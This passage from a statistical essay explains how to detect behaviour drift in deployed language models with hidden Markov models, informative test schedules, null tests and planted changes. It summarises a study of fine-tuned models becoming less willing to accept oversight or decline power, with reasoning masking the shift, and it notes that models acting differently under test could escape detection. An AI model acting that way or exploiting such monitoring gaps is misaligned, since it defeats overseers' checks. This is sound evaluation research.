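A reading of 15 is equally strong evidence in every row, but the old result counts for less as the gap grows. After a quarter, the conclusion depends mostly on the new reading.

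The third column levels off at 50% because the endpoint can switch to state B and back between tests. Two tests months apart, such as those of OpenAI's chat endpoint in August and October 2025, can therefore show that a model changed at least once, but not how many times.

A bad test result can go out of date faster than a good one. Suppose the chance of decline is still 2% a week but the chance of recovery is 40%. If a test shows for certain that the endpoint is in state B, the chance that it is in state B four weeks later is only 16%. The chance of finding it in state B after a test that shows state A for certain never rises above 4.8%.

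### Harmless and informative dates

Irregular dates do no harm if their causes, such as a public holiday or a budget cut, are unrelated to the AI model's behaviour. The standard hidden Markov model assumes this. *Efficient Learning and Decoding of the Continuous-Time Hidden Markov Model* (2021) describes a version in which observation times are independent of the states and of the times at which the states change.

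A weaker condition is enough. According to *Nonparametric Estimation of Transition Intensities in Interval‐Censored Markov Multistate Models Without Loops*, the date of the next visit may depend on everything known at the last visit, but not on what the process has done since. When the state is hidden, "everything known" must be limited to the readings and other information included in the analysis. A tester can therefore follow a rule such as "after 12 or more failures, test again in three days" without biasing the fitted model, as long as the model is fitted to every reading. A simple average of the readings would still be too high, because the rule produces more readings when the endpoint is in state B.

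Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades, because sick people see doctors more often than healthy people do. *Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* (Gasparini, Abrams and colleagues, 2019) uses a classification by Gruger, Kay and Schumacher that carries over well to model testing.

| Pattern in medicine | Equivalent for a deployed model | Can the analysis ignore the timing? |
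|---|---|---|
| Examinations at regular intervals | A test every Monday | Yes |
| Random sampling | A test whenever a shared server is free | Yes |
| The doctor decides, based on the last examination | A retest soon after a bad reading | Yes, if the analysis includes the information behind the decision |
| The patient decides, based on how they feel | A test after users complain | No |

A monitoring alert falls between the last two rows. If a jump in log probabilities prompts a test, the test date depends on something that happened after the previous test. But the tester has a record of the alert and can use it to raise the transition probability, as with an announced update. If nothing else influenced the decision to test, the date then adds no information. Complaints are harder to treat this way, because they often reach the tester informally and nobody records the weeks without them.

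### Testing more when users complain

Suppose an endpoint spends one fifth of its time in the state with an 8% failure rate and the rest in the state with a 4% failure rate. The tester runs the suite once a month. When the endpoint is in the 8% state, user complaints prompt three extra tests a month.

Over ten months, the endpoint typically spends eight months in the good state, which produce eight readings. It spends two months in the bad state, which also produce eight readings, four in each month. Half of all readings therefore come from the bad state, and the simple average is

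$$0.5 \times 4\% + 0.5 \times 8\% = 6\%$$

The true average over time is

$$0.8 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 8\% = 4.8\%$$

A longer series doesn't help, because the same imbalance continues every year. The scheduled tests alone give the right answer on average, since one in five of them falls in the bad state. Weighting each reading by the inverse of the testing rate would also work. The eight readings from the bad state would each count as a quarter of a reading, two in total, and the average would again be 4.8%. But calculating those weights requires knowing when the endpoint was in the bad state, which is what the analysis is meant to determine.

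Testing only at release usually produces the opposite bias. Suppose a developer releases only versions that pass its tests, so that every version starts in the good state and enters the bad state only through later faults. Every reading then comes from the good state. The average is 4%, which is too low, and a hidden Markov model fitted to these readings would find no drift. Serving faults such as Anthropic's in 2025 can begin on any day, so release tests could miss them all.

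The direction of the bias isn't always this easy to predict. Yang, Shi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects*, point out that the sickest patients may visit less often if they have poor access to care. Similarly, a fault that makes an endpoint return errors could prevent tests during the endpoint's worst hours.

### A joint model of readings and dates

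The tester can model the test dates instead of trying to remove their effect. In a Markov-modulated marked Poisson process, the hidden state governs both the rate of testing and the readings. "Marked" means each event, here a test, comes with a measurement. While the endpoint is in state $i$, triggered tests occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda_i$, and each one produces a reading from that state's emission distribution.

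To fit the model, the tester needs the probability that no triggered test occurs during a gap. In a short time $h$, an endpoint in state $i$ has no triggered test with probability about $1 - \lambda_i h$. Combining this with the chance of changing state gives a matrix of about $I + (Q - \Lambda)h$ for each short step, where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of testing rates. Over a gap of length $y$, these steps multiply to $\exp((Q-\Lambda)y)$. Entry $(i, j)$ of this matrix is the probability that an endpoint starting the gap in state $i$ ends it in state $j$ with no triggered test in between.

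A reading $x$ then updates the state probabilities through one of two matrix products, where $P(x)$ has the probability of the reading in each state on its diagonal:

$$\text{triggered test: } \exp((Q-\Lambda)y)\,\Lambda\,P(x) \qquad\qquad \text{scheduled test: } \exp((Q-\Lambda)y)\,P(x)$$

The extra $\Lambda$ accounts for the timing of the triggered test. A scheduled test would have happened anyway, so its date gives no information about the state. *A Joint Model for Multistate Disease Processes and Random Informative Observation Times* (Lange, Hubbard and colleagues, 2015) introduced this combination for medical records that contain both routine screening and visits prompted by symptoms.

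Test dates can be as informative as the scores. Suppose triggered tests occur at a rate of 0.2 a month in state A, because some complaints are unfounded, and 3 a month in state B. A triggered test then favours state B by 15 to 1 before its result is known, which is stronger evidence than a reading of 15 failures. A month without a triggered test favours state A by about 16 to 1, provided the endpoint stayed in one state all month.

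A tester with a weekly series can get a similar effect more simply. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) treats "no test" as a possible result at each time point, with a probability that depends on the hidden state. If a test occurs in a given week with probability $r_i$ in state $i$, a week without a test has probability $1-r_i$, and a reading of $x$ has probability $r_i f(x \mid S_t = i)$. The ordinary weekly algorithms then work unchanged.

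The continuous-time version makes several assumptions about the triggered tests:

- **The rate depends only on the current state.** A news story that prompts complaints about a healthy model breaks this assumption. So does a cluster of reruns after one complaint, because each rerun makes the next more likely.
- **Given the state, the reading doesn't depend on why the test took place.** If users complain about one kind of answer and the tester adds prompts of that kind, triggered readings will be worse than scheduled ones in the same state.
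- **A test and a change of state never happen at the same moment.** A test that a tester runs because of a new release violates this, so it is better to treat release tests as a separate category and use the release date as an update indicator.
- **Testing doesn't affect the state.** If the tester reports a bad result and the provider fixes the fault, the test itself has shortened the stay in state B.

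### What medical studies found

Lange and colleagues simulated patients who moved back and forth between health and disease and saw a doctor eight times as often when ill. An analysis that ignored the reasons for the visits overestimated the rate of falling ill and underestimated the rate of recovery. These errors shrank when the researchers added regular visits, or when patients had similar visit rates whether sick or healthy. A joint model of the disease and the visit times estimated both rates without bias.

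Selectively chosen dates can also bias the estimated emission distribution. In a simulation of cancer screening, the test detected 70% of cancers, but the estimate was only 40% when symptoms prompted a fifth of the visits and the analysis ignored this. The equivalent for a drift series would be a badly wrong estimate of the failure rate in state B, even with accurate readings.

The effect was much smaller in the researchers' real data, from 2,936 women with a history of breast cancer. The best-fitting model estimated that symptoms prompted about eight times as many visits in women with an undetected new cancer as in women who had been healthy for some time. Ignoring this changed the estimated number of cancers only slightly, probably because such visits were rare. The women averaged 0.98 scheduled mammogram visits a year and 0.018 visits prompted by symptoms.

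Gasparini and colleagues compared five methods on 1,000 simulated datasets per scenario, each with 200 patients. The methods estimated a treatment's effect on a continuous measurement, not switching between states. When visits and measurements shared an unrecorded cause, ignoring the visits biased the estimated effect. The joint model did best, partly because the researchers had generated the data from that same model. Two common corrections, adjusting for each patient's total number of visits and using inverse weights based on recorded information, did worse than ignoring the visits. A tester who adds "number of tests this year" to a regression may therefore make the bias worse.

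Two other scenarios in the study bear on how to schedule tests. When visit times depended only on treatment and earlier recorded measurements, the ordinary model had little or no bias in the treatment effect, which fits the weaker condition described above. When the researchers added a planned yearly visit to sparse, strongly informative ones, the ordinary model's bias disappeared. The joint model also got the treatment effect right there, but it estimated the link between visits and health badly, and in a typical dataset it got the direction wrong. This was probably because it treated planned and unplanned visits as one process, which is a good reason to label each visit as planned or unplanned.

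The timing of measurements helps most when their values barely distinguish the hidden states. In *Bayesian inference for the Markov-modulated Poisson process with an outcome process*, Luo and Sherlock (2024) simulated 50 patients whose measurements averaged 0.8 in one state and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Visits were three times as frequent in the second state. The sampler explored the possible answers adequately when it used the visit times, but without them it had probably not converged after 20,000 rounds.

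Luo and Sherlock also analysed the records of 1,000 Montreal patients with the lung disease COPD. Leaving out the visit times made patients seem to stay longer in the milder state. Lange and colleagues found the reverse in their simulations, where healthy patients seemed to fall ill too soon. The two models differ in several ways. For instance, Luo and Sherlock had to infer deaths partly from patients who stopped visiting, because the Montreal records didn't include them. A tester therefore can't assume that ignoring evaluation dates will exaggerate drift.

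### When the recorded reason is wrong

A joint model can also wrongly infer bad behaviour from frequent testing. Suppose an engineer runs the suite three extra times in one day to debug a script, and the log records all three runs as responses to complaints. Each run gives 8 failures, exactly the average for state A. The three scores alone favour state A by more than 2,000 to 1, but with the invented rates above, the three recorded complaints favour state B by about 3,000 to 1. The model would therefore assign state B a slightly higher probability at the end of the day than at the start.

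Something similar may have happened when Mews, Surmann and colleagues fitted a two-state joint model to 112,297 insurance records from 470 German patients with COPD (*Markov-modulated marked Poisson processes for modelling disease dynamics*, 2022). Patients saw a doctor about every 8 days in one state and about every 34 days in the other. The amounts of medication prescribed in the two states overlapped so much that the model assigned states mainly from the timing of visits. The researchers acknowledge that the states may represent only how often patients visited a doctor, and not how severe their disease was.

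Lange and colleagues warn that an error in any one part of the model affects all the estimates. A tester can check for this by fitting the model once with the test dates and once without them. If state B appears only when the dates are included, the evidence for it comes from the testers' choice of dates.

Correcting for only part of the selection can leave more bias than correcting for none of it. In medical records, Yang, Shi and Mukherjee distinguish the patient's decision to visit from the doctor's decision to order a particular blood test. Even among patients with at least one glucose result, the typical patient had one at only 9.1% of visits. In simulations, methods that corrected for the timing of visits but assumed a measurement at each one could be more biased than methods that corrected for neither decision. Similarly, a tester might open an investigation after a complaint, try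 a few prompts by hand, and run the full suite only if the answers look bad. A log of full runs alone would omit the investigations in which the tester decided not to run the suite.

The type of test can depend on the state too. Ikesu, Taguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Prognosis of high‐risk human papillomavirus‐related cervical lesions*, fitted a continuous-time hidden Markov model to data from 729 patients at a Tokyo hospital. After the first visit, gynaecologists decided when to examine a tissue sample as well as loose cells, and did so especially when a lesion looked worse than before. If the two results disagreed, the researchers used the more severe one. They estimated a single set of error rates for all visits, even though some examinations were more thorough than others. Lange and colleagues, by contrast, gave mammograms and biopsies separate error rates. A tester who uses a stronger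 judge or a longer suite for triggered tests should likewise give those tests their own emission distribution.

### A practical schedule

The simplest protection is a series of tests whose dates nobody chooses in response to the model's behaviour. The tester can add triggered tests freely, as long as the two kinds remain distinguishable:

1. Set the dates in advance, for example by drawing one random day in each week. A test every Monday is also valid if Mondays are typical, but it could always fall just before or just after a provider's regular updates.
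2. Run each scheduled test even if a triggered test took place the day before. Cancelling it would make the scheduled dates depend on the complaints.
3. Label each triggered test before seeing its score, and give the reason: a complaint, a monitoring alert, a release or debugging.
4. Record scheduled tests that didn't take place, with the cause. An endpoint that was returning errors is a different case from a tester who was on holiday.

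Recording the date an evaluation actually ran matters as much as planning it. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a Toronto arthritis clinic where patients were due for X-rays every two years, but the actual intervals varied widely. The analysis had to assume that this variation was unrelated to the disease. Someone testing an AI model can check the equivalent assumption by logging every delay and its cause.

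The tester should first estimate the average failure rate and the switching rates from the scheduled tests. A joint model can then add the triggered tests, which help to date changes and describe the bad state. If the two analyses differ by more than their uncertainty can explain, the tester should first check the joint model's description of why tests were triggered. To decide whether to investigate a problem today, the tester should use every available reading.

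More frequent scheduled tests also reduce the error in a simple average of all the results. In the complaints example, where the true figure is 4.8%, the simple average was 6% with monthly scheduled tests. With the same three extra tests a month in the bad state, it would be 5.2% with weekly scheduled tests and 4.9% with daily ones.

The right test frequency also depends on how long faults last. A monthly test would certainly have fallen within the longest of Anthropic's three coding-tool changes, but it had an even chance of missing the 15-day change and an 87% chance of missing the 4-day one. A weekly test would have fallen within both of the longer changes and had slightly more than an even chance of falling within the shortest. Running 200 prompts a week costs about the same as running 800 once a month, so a tester on a fixed budget can usually afford to test weekly, though each reading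 will be noisier.

The date a series ends can also be informative. In *Independence conditions and the analysis of life history studies with intermittent observation*, Cook and Lawless (2021) jointly model the process, a person's visits, and the time at which those visits stop. A provider might withdraw an endpoint because it behaves badly, or a tester might stop following endpoints that never seem to change. In the second case, the remaining endpoints would make drift look more common than it is, so the tester should keep the discontinued series in any pooled estimate of the switching rate.

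## Checking the fitted model without ground truth

A tester can't look up the endpoint's true state to see whether a fitted hidden Markov model inferred it correctly, but can check the model indirectly. Most of these checks need only the readings and a computer. The tester can also create some ground truth, for example by deliberately changing an AI model and seeing whether the analysis detects the change.

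### Recovering known parameters

The first check uses only simulated scores. The tester picks plausible failure and switching rates, simulates about a hundred series with the real test dates and number of prompts, and fits each one exactly as they plan to fit the real series. The estimates should cluster around the chosen rates, and about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain them.

In the invented weekly series, one simulated year is usually enough to estimate state A's failure rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. State B's rate is much harder to estimate, because the endpoint may never enter that state during the year. If it spends three weeks there, the estimate will typically be wrong by at least 1.1 points, even if the tester knows which weeks they were. Signs of a failed fit are widely scattered estimates for state B, two nearly equal failure rates, or switching rates stuck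 at zero. Pooling several endpoints or holding some rates at values from earlier data remedies this.

Passing a test on data simulated from the fitted model shows that the procedure works when the model is correct. The tester can also check how it performs when the model is wrong, by simulating data with features the model leaves out. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, simulated 100 two-state series of 5,000 readings and added large errors to 0.5% of the readings. In the fitted two-state model, the second state's mean was 4.11 instead of 4.00, and its shape parameter was 2.28 instead of 2.50. A tester could likewise simulate shocks shared by a whole run, fit a model with binomial noise, and count the false switches.

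### Predicting later readings

The fitted model should also predict readings it hasn't seen. A common method, leave-one-out cross-validation, removes one reading at a time and predicts it from all the others. This is too easy for a time series because if week 20 is missing, the model can usually infer that week's state from weeks 19 and 21. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) points out that the method therefore tests interpolation rather than prediction.

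Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, recommend predicting each reading only from earlier ones. The tester sets aside the first $L$ readings to get started, then adds up the log probabilities that the model gave to each later reading just before it arrived:

$$\sum_{t=L}^{T-1} \log \Pr(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

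The rates must also come only from the first $t$ readings, so the tester refits the model every week. Bürkner and colleagues developed an approximation that avoids most of the refitting, but a year of weekly readings with $L = 25$ needs only 27 fits, so a computer can run them all without the approximation.

A model with one constant failure rate is a useful baseline. Suppose the last two readings in the invented series were both 15, so the hidden Markov model gives state B a probability of 0.76 for the coming week. It then gives a next reading of 14 a probability of 7.7%, compared with 1.6% under a constant rate of 4%, so its log score is 1.57 higher than the baseline's if that reading occurs. If the next reading is 8, its log score is 1.23 lower. A hidden Markov model that doesn't beat the constant rate over the whole series has found no drift that helps with prediction. In a quiet year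 the two models predict almost the same thing every week, so the comparison depends on the few weeks around a suspected change.

### Pseudo-residuals

A raw reading of 15 is surprising after a long spell in state A but ordinary after a spell in state B. Pseudo-residuals account for this. To calculate them, *An Introduction to Animal Movement Modeling with Hidden Markov Models using Stan* (2018) first finds $u_t$, the probability, given all earlier readings, of a reading no higher than the one observed. It then converts $u_t$ to the matching point on a standard normal curve, $r_t = \Phi^{-1}(u_t)$. If the model is correct, these residuals follow a standard normal distribution and are uncorrelated from week to week.

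Failure counts are whole numbers, so $u_t$ would jump in steps. Nasri, Rémillard and Thioub (2023), in *Are Information Criteria Good Enough*, use a standard remedy, which draws a random number $v_t$ between 0 and 1 and spreads each count over its step:

$$u_t = (1-v_t)\Pr(X_t < x_t) + v_t\Pr(X_t \le x_t)$$

Both probabilities are conditional on the earlier readings. If the endpoint was certainly in state A last week, a reading of 15 gives a $u_t$ between 0.972 and 0.982 and a residual of about 2. If it was certainly in state B, the same reading gives a residual between −0.33 and −0.07.

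| Pattern in the residuals | Possible cause in a drift series |
|---|---|
| Spread much wider than 1 | The emission distribution is too narrow, perhaps because it leaves out shared shocks |
| Spread much narrower than 1 | The emission distribution is too wide, as when binomial noise meets a fixed suite of very uneven prompts |
| A few extreme values | Broken test runs, or a rare state that the model lacks |
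| Neighbouring residuals resemble each other | A slowly changing judge, gradual drift, or too few states |

The last pattern rarely has a single explanation. In an ecological example, McClintock and colleagues found more correlation between neighbouring observations than their four-state model predicted. They could attribute it to a failure of either the Markov assumption or conditional independence.

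Clean residuals from a short series are only weak evidence that the model fits. Nasri and colleagues turned the residuals into a formal test, which a correct model would fail 5% of the time, and tried it on simulated counts from two states. In their harder experiments, a one-state model failed in only 8% to 10% of series with 100 readings and 27% to 29% of series with 500. The test did far better when each state's average was constant and the two averages were clearly different.

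The tester can look for more specific problems by simulating many series from the fitted model and comparing them with the real one. *hmmTMB* (2022), which describes a software package for hidden Markov models, suggests choosing a feature of the data and checking whether its observed value is far out in the tail of the simulated values. For a drift series, good features are the highest reading, the longest run of weeks with 12 or more failures, and the correlation between neighbouring weeks.

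### Shuffled dates

A hidden Markov model separates drift from noise by using the order of the readings. Shuffling destroys the order but keeps every reading, so it shows how much of the fit depends on order:

1. Fit the hidden Markov model, then fit a version that draws each week's state independently of the week before. Record how much higher the first log-likelihood is.
2. Leave the test dates in place, assign the readings to them at random, and repeat the first step.
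3. Do this 999 times. If $m$ of the shuffled series give a gain at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(m+1)/1000$.

Log probability tracking uses the same permutation idea. If the real series does no better than the shuffled ones, the tester has no evidence that the states persist, and independent shocks could explain the two states just as well.

Shuffling has little power against short faults. Suppose that a year has 52 weekly readings and two of them are high. The two high readings will be next to each other in one shuffle in 26, so even a real two-week fault only just reaches the usual 5% level. With three high readings, all three would be in a row in about one shuffle in 440. A one-week fault can't reach that level at all, because a single high reading looks much the same wherever it falls.

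The shuffle test requires the readings to be interchangeable if nothing has changed. If the suite grew from 200 prompts to 400 in June, the tester should shuffle the readings from before and after the change separately. The tester should also move several runs from the same day as a block. A series can also pass the test because the judge keeps switching, rather than the endpoint.

### Sensitivity to the prior

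Two consecutive readings of 15 gave state B a probability of 0.77 when the chance of a switch was 2% a week. That probability would be 0.46 if the chance were 0.5%, and 0.90 if it were 5%. All three switching rates are well within the 95% range of the prior suggested earlier. If a tester investigates whenever state B is more likely than not, the decision depends on a rate that the tester can hardly estimate from a year of data.

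The tester should therefore list which inferred changes still appear with a lower switching rate, with a higher one, and with different priors for the failure rates. A change that appears under only one reasonable prior should be treated as a suspicion and tested further.

### Why information criteria choose too many states

A model with more states always fits at least as well, so analysts usually choose the number of states with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The two most common are

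$$\text{AIC} = -2\log\mathcal{L} + 2p, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\log\mathcal{L} + p\log T$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the highest likelihood the model can reach, $p$ is its number of parameters and $T$ is the number of readings. The analyst picks the model with the lowest value.

Pohle and colleagues tested both criteria on series with two true states. They also tested a third criterion, ICL, which favours clearly separated states. The data broke one assumption of the fitted model in each of seven scenarios, and the model was correct in an eighth. The table shows how often each criterion selected two states from a range of two to five, and gives a rough equivalent of each scenario in a drift series.

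| Departure from the fitted model | Equivalent in a drift series | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few outliers | Broken test runs | 0% | 30% | 58% |
| Wrong shape of emission distribution | Rare, severe shared shocks | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Switching rates that vary over time | More updates at certain times | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Differences between individuals | Pooled endpoints with different failure rates | 3% | 79% | 96% |
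| Lengths of stay not geometric | Updates on a regular schedule | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Switching depends on the last two states | Fewer switches just after a switch | 0% | 2% | 92% |
| Persistent variation within a state | A slowly changing judge | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| None | None | 37% | 100% | 100% |

The extra states absorb whatever structure the model leaves out. Suppose the readings in state B really come from a mixture of two distributions. A three-state model can reproduce this exactly by splitting state B in two and giving both halves the same chance of returning to state A. The likelihood rises even though the endpoint still has only two conditions.

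More data makes the problem worse. With binomial noise, going from two states to three adds five parameters. If the third state improves the log-likelihood by an average of 0.01 per reading, the first term of both criteria falls by $0.02T$. The AIC penalty for the extra parameters is fixed at 10, so AIC selects three states after 500 readings. The BIC penalty is $5\log T$, which grows more slowly than $0.02T$, so BIC selects three states after about 1,900.

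In a real example, Pohle and colleagues fitted models to 25,103 hourly locations of one female muskox in Greenland, expecting three or four kinds of behaviour, such as resting, feeding and moving. Both AIC and BIC kept improving as they added states, up to nine, the most they tried. The five-state model already had two states with hardly any movement, averaging 3.4 and 10.8 metres an hour. The collar's location error was about 10 metres, so the difference between those states may have been measurement noise. The extra states may also have been absorbing a daily cycle that none of the models included, since that cycle was weaker in the residuals with five states than with two.

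The criteria also lack a firm theoretical basis here. Dupont, Marcoux and colleagues (2024), in *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models*, note that a model with too many states has no unique best fit, which breaks an assumption behind both. They propose maximising a log-likelihood with two penalties:

$$\log\mathcal{L} + C\sum_{j}\log\pi_j - \sum_{j} p_\lambda(\mu_{j+1}-\mu_j)$$

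The first penalty discourages states that occupy a small share of the time, $\pi_j$. The second favours merging states with nearly equal averages, $\mu_j$ and $\mu_{j+1}$, but levels off once the averages are far apart. In the paper's simulations, this method found the right number of states more often than AIC or BIC when the model was misspecified. It could be a poor choice for detecting drift, though, because the first penalty discourages states that represent brief, rare faults.

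Bayesian methods have the same problem. *Sequential Bayesian Learning for Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2023) shows that with a suitable prior on the transitions, an analyst can deliberately include too many states and the model will almost never visit the extra ones. In its example, a five-state model predicted as well as a three-state one and hardly used two of its states. But Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that for a wide class of mixture models, even a slight error in the assumed shape of the components makes the inferred number of components grow without limit as data accumulates. If the prior sets a maximum, the inferred number typically settles there. Their proof covers independent observations, not hidden Markov models, but Pohle and colleagues' simulations suggest that hidden Markov models behave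 in much the same way.

A year of weekly readings can also produce the opposite error, choosing too few states. In the harder count experiments by Nasri and colleagues, which had 250 readings and two true states, BIC chose a single state in every series. ICL has the same weakness when states overlap. In two further simulations by Pohle and colleagues with three overlapping states, ICL chose only two states more than 60% of the time.

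Pohle and colleagues conclude that no formal criterion is enough on its own to choose the number of states. They advise choosing a plausible range in advance, inspecting each fitted model and its residuals, and using the criteria only as guidance. If two models remain equally reasonable, the analyst should report both. For a drift series, the range should start at one state, since the endpoint may not have changed. For each added state, the tester should check which readings it explains. If state C consists of one broken run, or begins on the day the judge changed, the remedy is a better emission distribution.

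### Null tests, planted changes and withheld dates

The fitted model could pass all the checks so far even if its inferred states were unrelated to the served model's behaviour. To test whether they are related, the tester needs some periods in which they know whether the served model changed.

A null test provides data from periods when the model's behaviour does not change. The tester runs a pinned model through the whole procedure, including the judge and the weekly schedule, and fits the hidden Markov model to the results as if they came from a deployed endpoint. Any switch the fit finds is a false alarm.

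To test the opposite case, a colleague can plant changes by replacing the pinned model with an altered version in randomly chosen weeks, without telling the person who fits the hidden Markov model. Some of the changes should be small and some short, since any method will detect a model that suddenly complies with everything. They should also resemble real faults, because a method that detects a new system prompt may still miss a serving bug that affects 16% of requests.

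The best available check on the deployed endpoint is to compare the inferred switches with a list of dated updates that the tester withheld from the fit. Alerts from log probability tracking can add dates for unannounced changes. Some matches may be coincidental. If the record lists four updates in a year, each with a separate three-week window, the windows cover 12 of the 52 weeks. A single switch placed at random would fall inside a window 23% of the time, so one match is weak evidence. Three switches placed independently at random would all fall inside windows about 1% of the time. Mismatches are harder to interpret, because some updates don't affect safety and some changes go unannounced.

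### False alarms, delay and calibration

If the true state is known for some periods, the tester can report three scores. These scores require a rule for raising an alarm, such as a filtered probability of state B above 0.5. Smoothed probabilities would be unfair here because they use readings from after the decision.

- **False alarms a year:** the number of alarms in periods without a change, divided by the total length of those periods in years.
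- **Detection delay:** the time from a known change to the first alarm after it. The tester should report missed changes separately, since leaving them out makes the average delay look better.
- **Calibration:** whether the probabilities match the frequencies. Of the weeks to which the model gives a probability of about 0.8, the endpoint should have been in state B in about 80%.

The Brier score is one summary that reflects calibration. It is the average of $(\phi_t - s_t)^2$, where $\phi_t$ is the filtered probability of state B in week $t$ and $s_t$ is 1 if the endpoint was in state B and 0 if not. Lower is better, but a low score is easy to get when state B is rare. If the endpoint is in state B for 5% of weeks, a forecaster who answers "5%" every week scores 0.0475 without looking at any readings.

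With only a few known changes to test against, all three scores are very imprecise. If a method raises no false alarms in one year of null testing, its true rate could still be as high as 3 a year, because a method with that rate has a 5% chance of raising none in a year. Ruling out a rate above one a year takes three years without a false alarm, or one such year on each of three pinned models if their errors are unrelated, which is doubtful if they share a judge. If the method catches all five planted changes, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55%. From five detection delays, the tester can conclude only that the median delay probably lies between the shortest and the longest.

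Calibration is even harder to check, because weeks within one episode aren't independent. Twenty independent forecasts of 0.8 would let the tester estimate the true frequency only to within about 18 percentage points either way, and twenty weeks from three episodes provide far less information. Planted changes can also make a good model look badly calibrated. If the colleague puts the altered version in place for half of all weeks, the model's prior that switches are rare will be wrong for the experiment even if it is right for the real endpoint.

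Simulation can provide thousands of known changes, enough to estimate all three scores precisely, but only for data that meet the model's assumptions. These scores are best treated as an upper limit on the method's performance.

### Kaplan's graded doses

Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026) makes the most careful use so far of null tests and planted changes on language models. It measures how well a set of questions can detect a known change. The paper doesn't use a hidden Markov model, but the sensitivity of the questions limits what any model fitted to the answers can detect.

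Kaplan tested two small open-weight models on three batteries of questions. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which doesn't. The first battery tested whether the model would decline extra resources or power that it didn't need, and the second tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. The first two each had 30 questions in six paraphrases. The third had 35 harmful requests. Another language model classified the answers.

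Kaplan created drift by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He always compared each model with the same model trained only on correct answers, because even harmless fine-tuning can change behaviour.

In the null test, 40 versions of the models answered every question twice. On the self-interest battery, a version's two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but the average difference across all 40 versions was 0.6 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons on this battery, which is the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in 1 comparison on the oversight battery and none on harmful requests.

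Kaplan then split the variance in six self-interest comparisons by source. The models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of it and the classifier for 2% to 16%. The rest, up to 25%, came from real differences in how much each question shifted. Correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to 3, so adding questions would reduce the noise more than improving the classifier.

The smallest detectable shift is 2.8 standard errors, the size that a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, because nearly all its answers were good and so varied little. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. On harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so a rise in failures from 4% to 8% would usually go undetected.

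The next table shows the change in the share of good answers on the self-interest battery, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable change until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced answers that shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, although the result at 25% was still within the noise. Readings of Qwen's internal activations also moved steadily. At 75% harmful data, the power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%.

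A little reasoning before the answer hid most of the shift. In a separate experiment at 75% harmful, the shift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it. Under 2% of replies combined plotting in the reasoning with a clean answer, so that pattern doesn't explain the smaller shift. Kaplan suggests that training on direct answers may have changed those more than answers that follow reasoning, or that reasoning may restore the effect of the original safety training, but the experiments don't show which explanation is right.

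The study covers two small models, and their drift came from deliberate fine-tuning rather than a provider's updates. Most doses had only one training run. The questions were rated 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests, so a model that behaves differently in tests could have escaped detection. Readings of the same unmodified model on different servers differed by up to about 3 points, as large as the smallest detectable shift. The null test compared samples within each version, so it didn't cover this variation. The reasoning-on results compare versions on different servers. Server variation can't explain a gap of 29 points between two settings, but it makes the small differences in the top row uninterpretable.

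### What a fitted state of "no change" means

Suppose a tester ran Qwen's self-interest battery every week with reasoning on, and the provider switched mid-year to the version trained on 75% harmful data. A hidden Markov model would probably report one state throughout. That would be nearly right for answers given after reasoning, since Kaplan puts any shift within about 3 points, ignoring variation between servers. But the weights would have changed a great deal, and a user who turned reasoning off would get very different answers.

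The date of a switch can mislead in the same way. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding tool in March 2026. If earlier training had damaged a model's direct answers, a cut like that could expose the problem months later. The fitted model would correctly date the change in what users received, but a tester who looked for the cause only in that week would attribute the change to the new setting and overlook the earlier training.

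Where the endpoint allows it, the tester should run the suite with reasoning on and off and treat the two as separate suites in one emission distribution. An update that affects only direct answers can then appear as a new state. The tester should also keep the batteries separate, because combining their scores can hide a large change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, fully harmful training lowered good answers by about 18 points on self-interest and 16 on oversight, but the combined score over seven dimensions fell by only 2.6, which was within the noise.

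A report of "no change" should also state how large a change could have gone undetected, which depends on how long the change lasted. With binomial noise, a test on a year of the invented series has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 1.1 percentage points that lasts half the year, 2 points that lasts four weeks, or 4 points that lasts one week. These figures assume that the tester knows which weeks to compare. A hidden Markov model also has to find those weeks, so it can miss larger changes.

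## A published hidden Markov analysis of language models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a hidden Markov model to dated safety readings from a deployed language model. The nearest is a July 2026 paper by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, which models success on successive tasks within one long conversation. In this study, time is a task's position in the conversation, and the readings are right or wrong answers instead of safety scores. But the statistical problem is similar, because the researchers must also decide whether a run of failures reflects a lasting change of state or bad luck. They conclude that analysts who ignore such states may be overconfident about a model's reliability, but their results are weak evidence for this.

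### One long conversation

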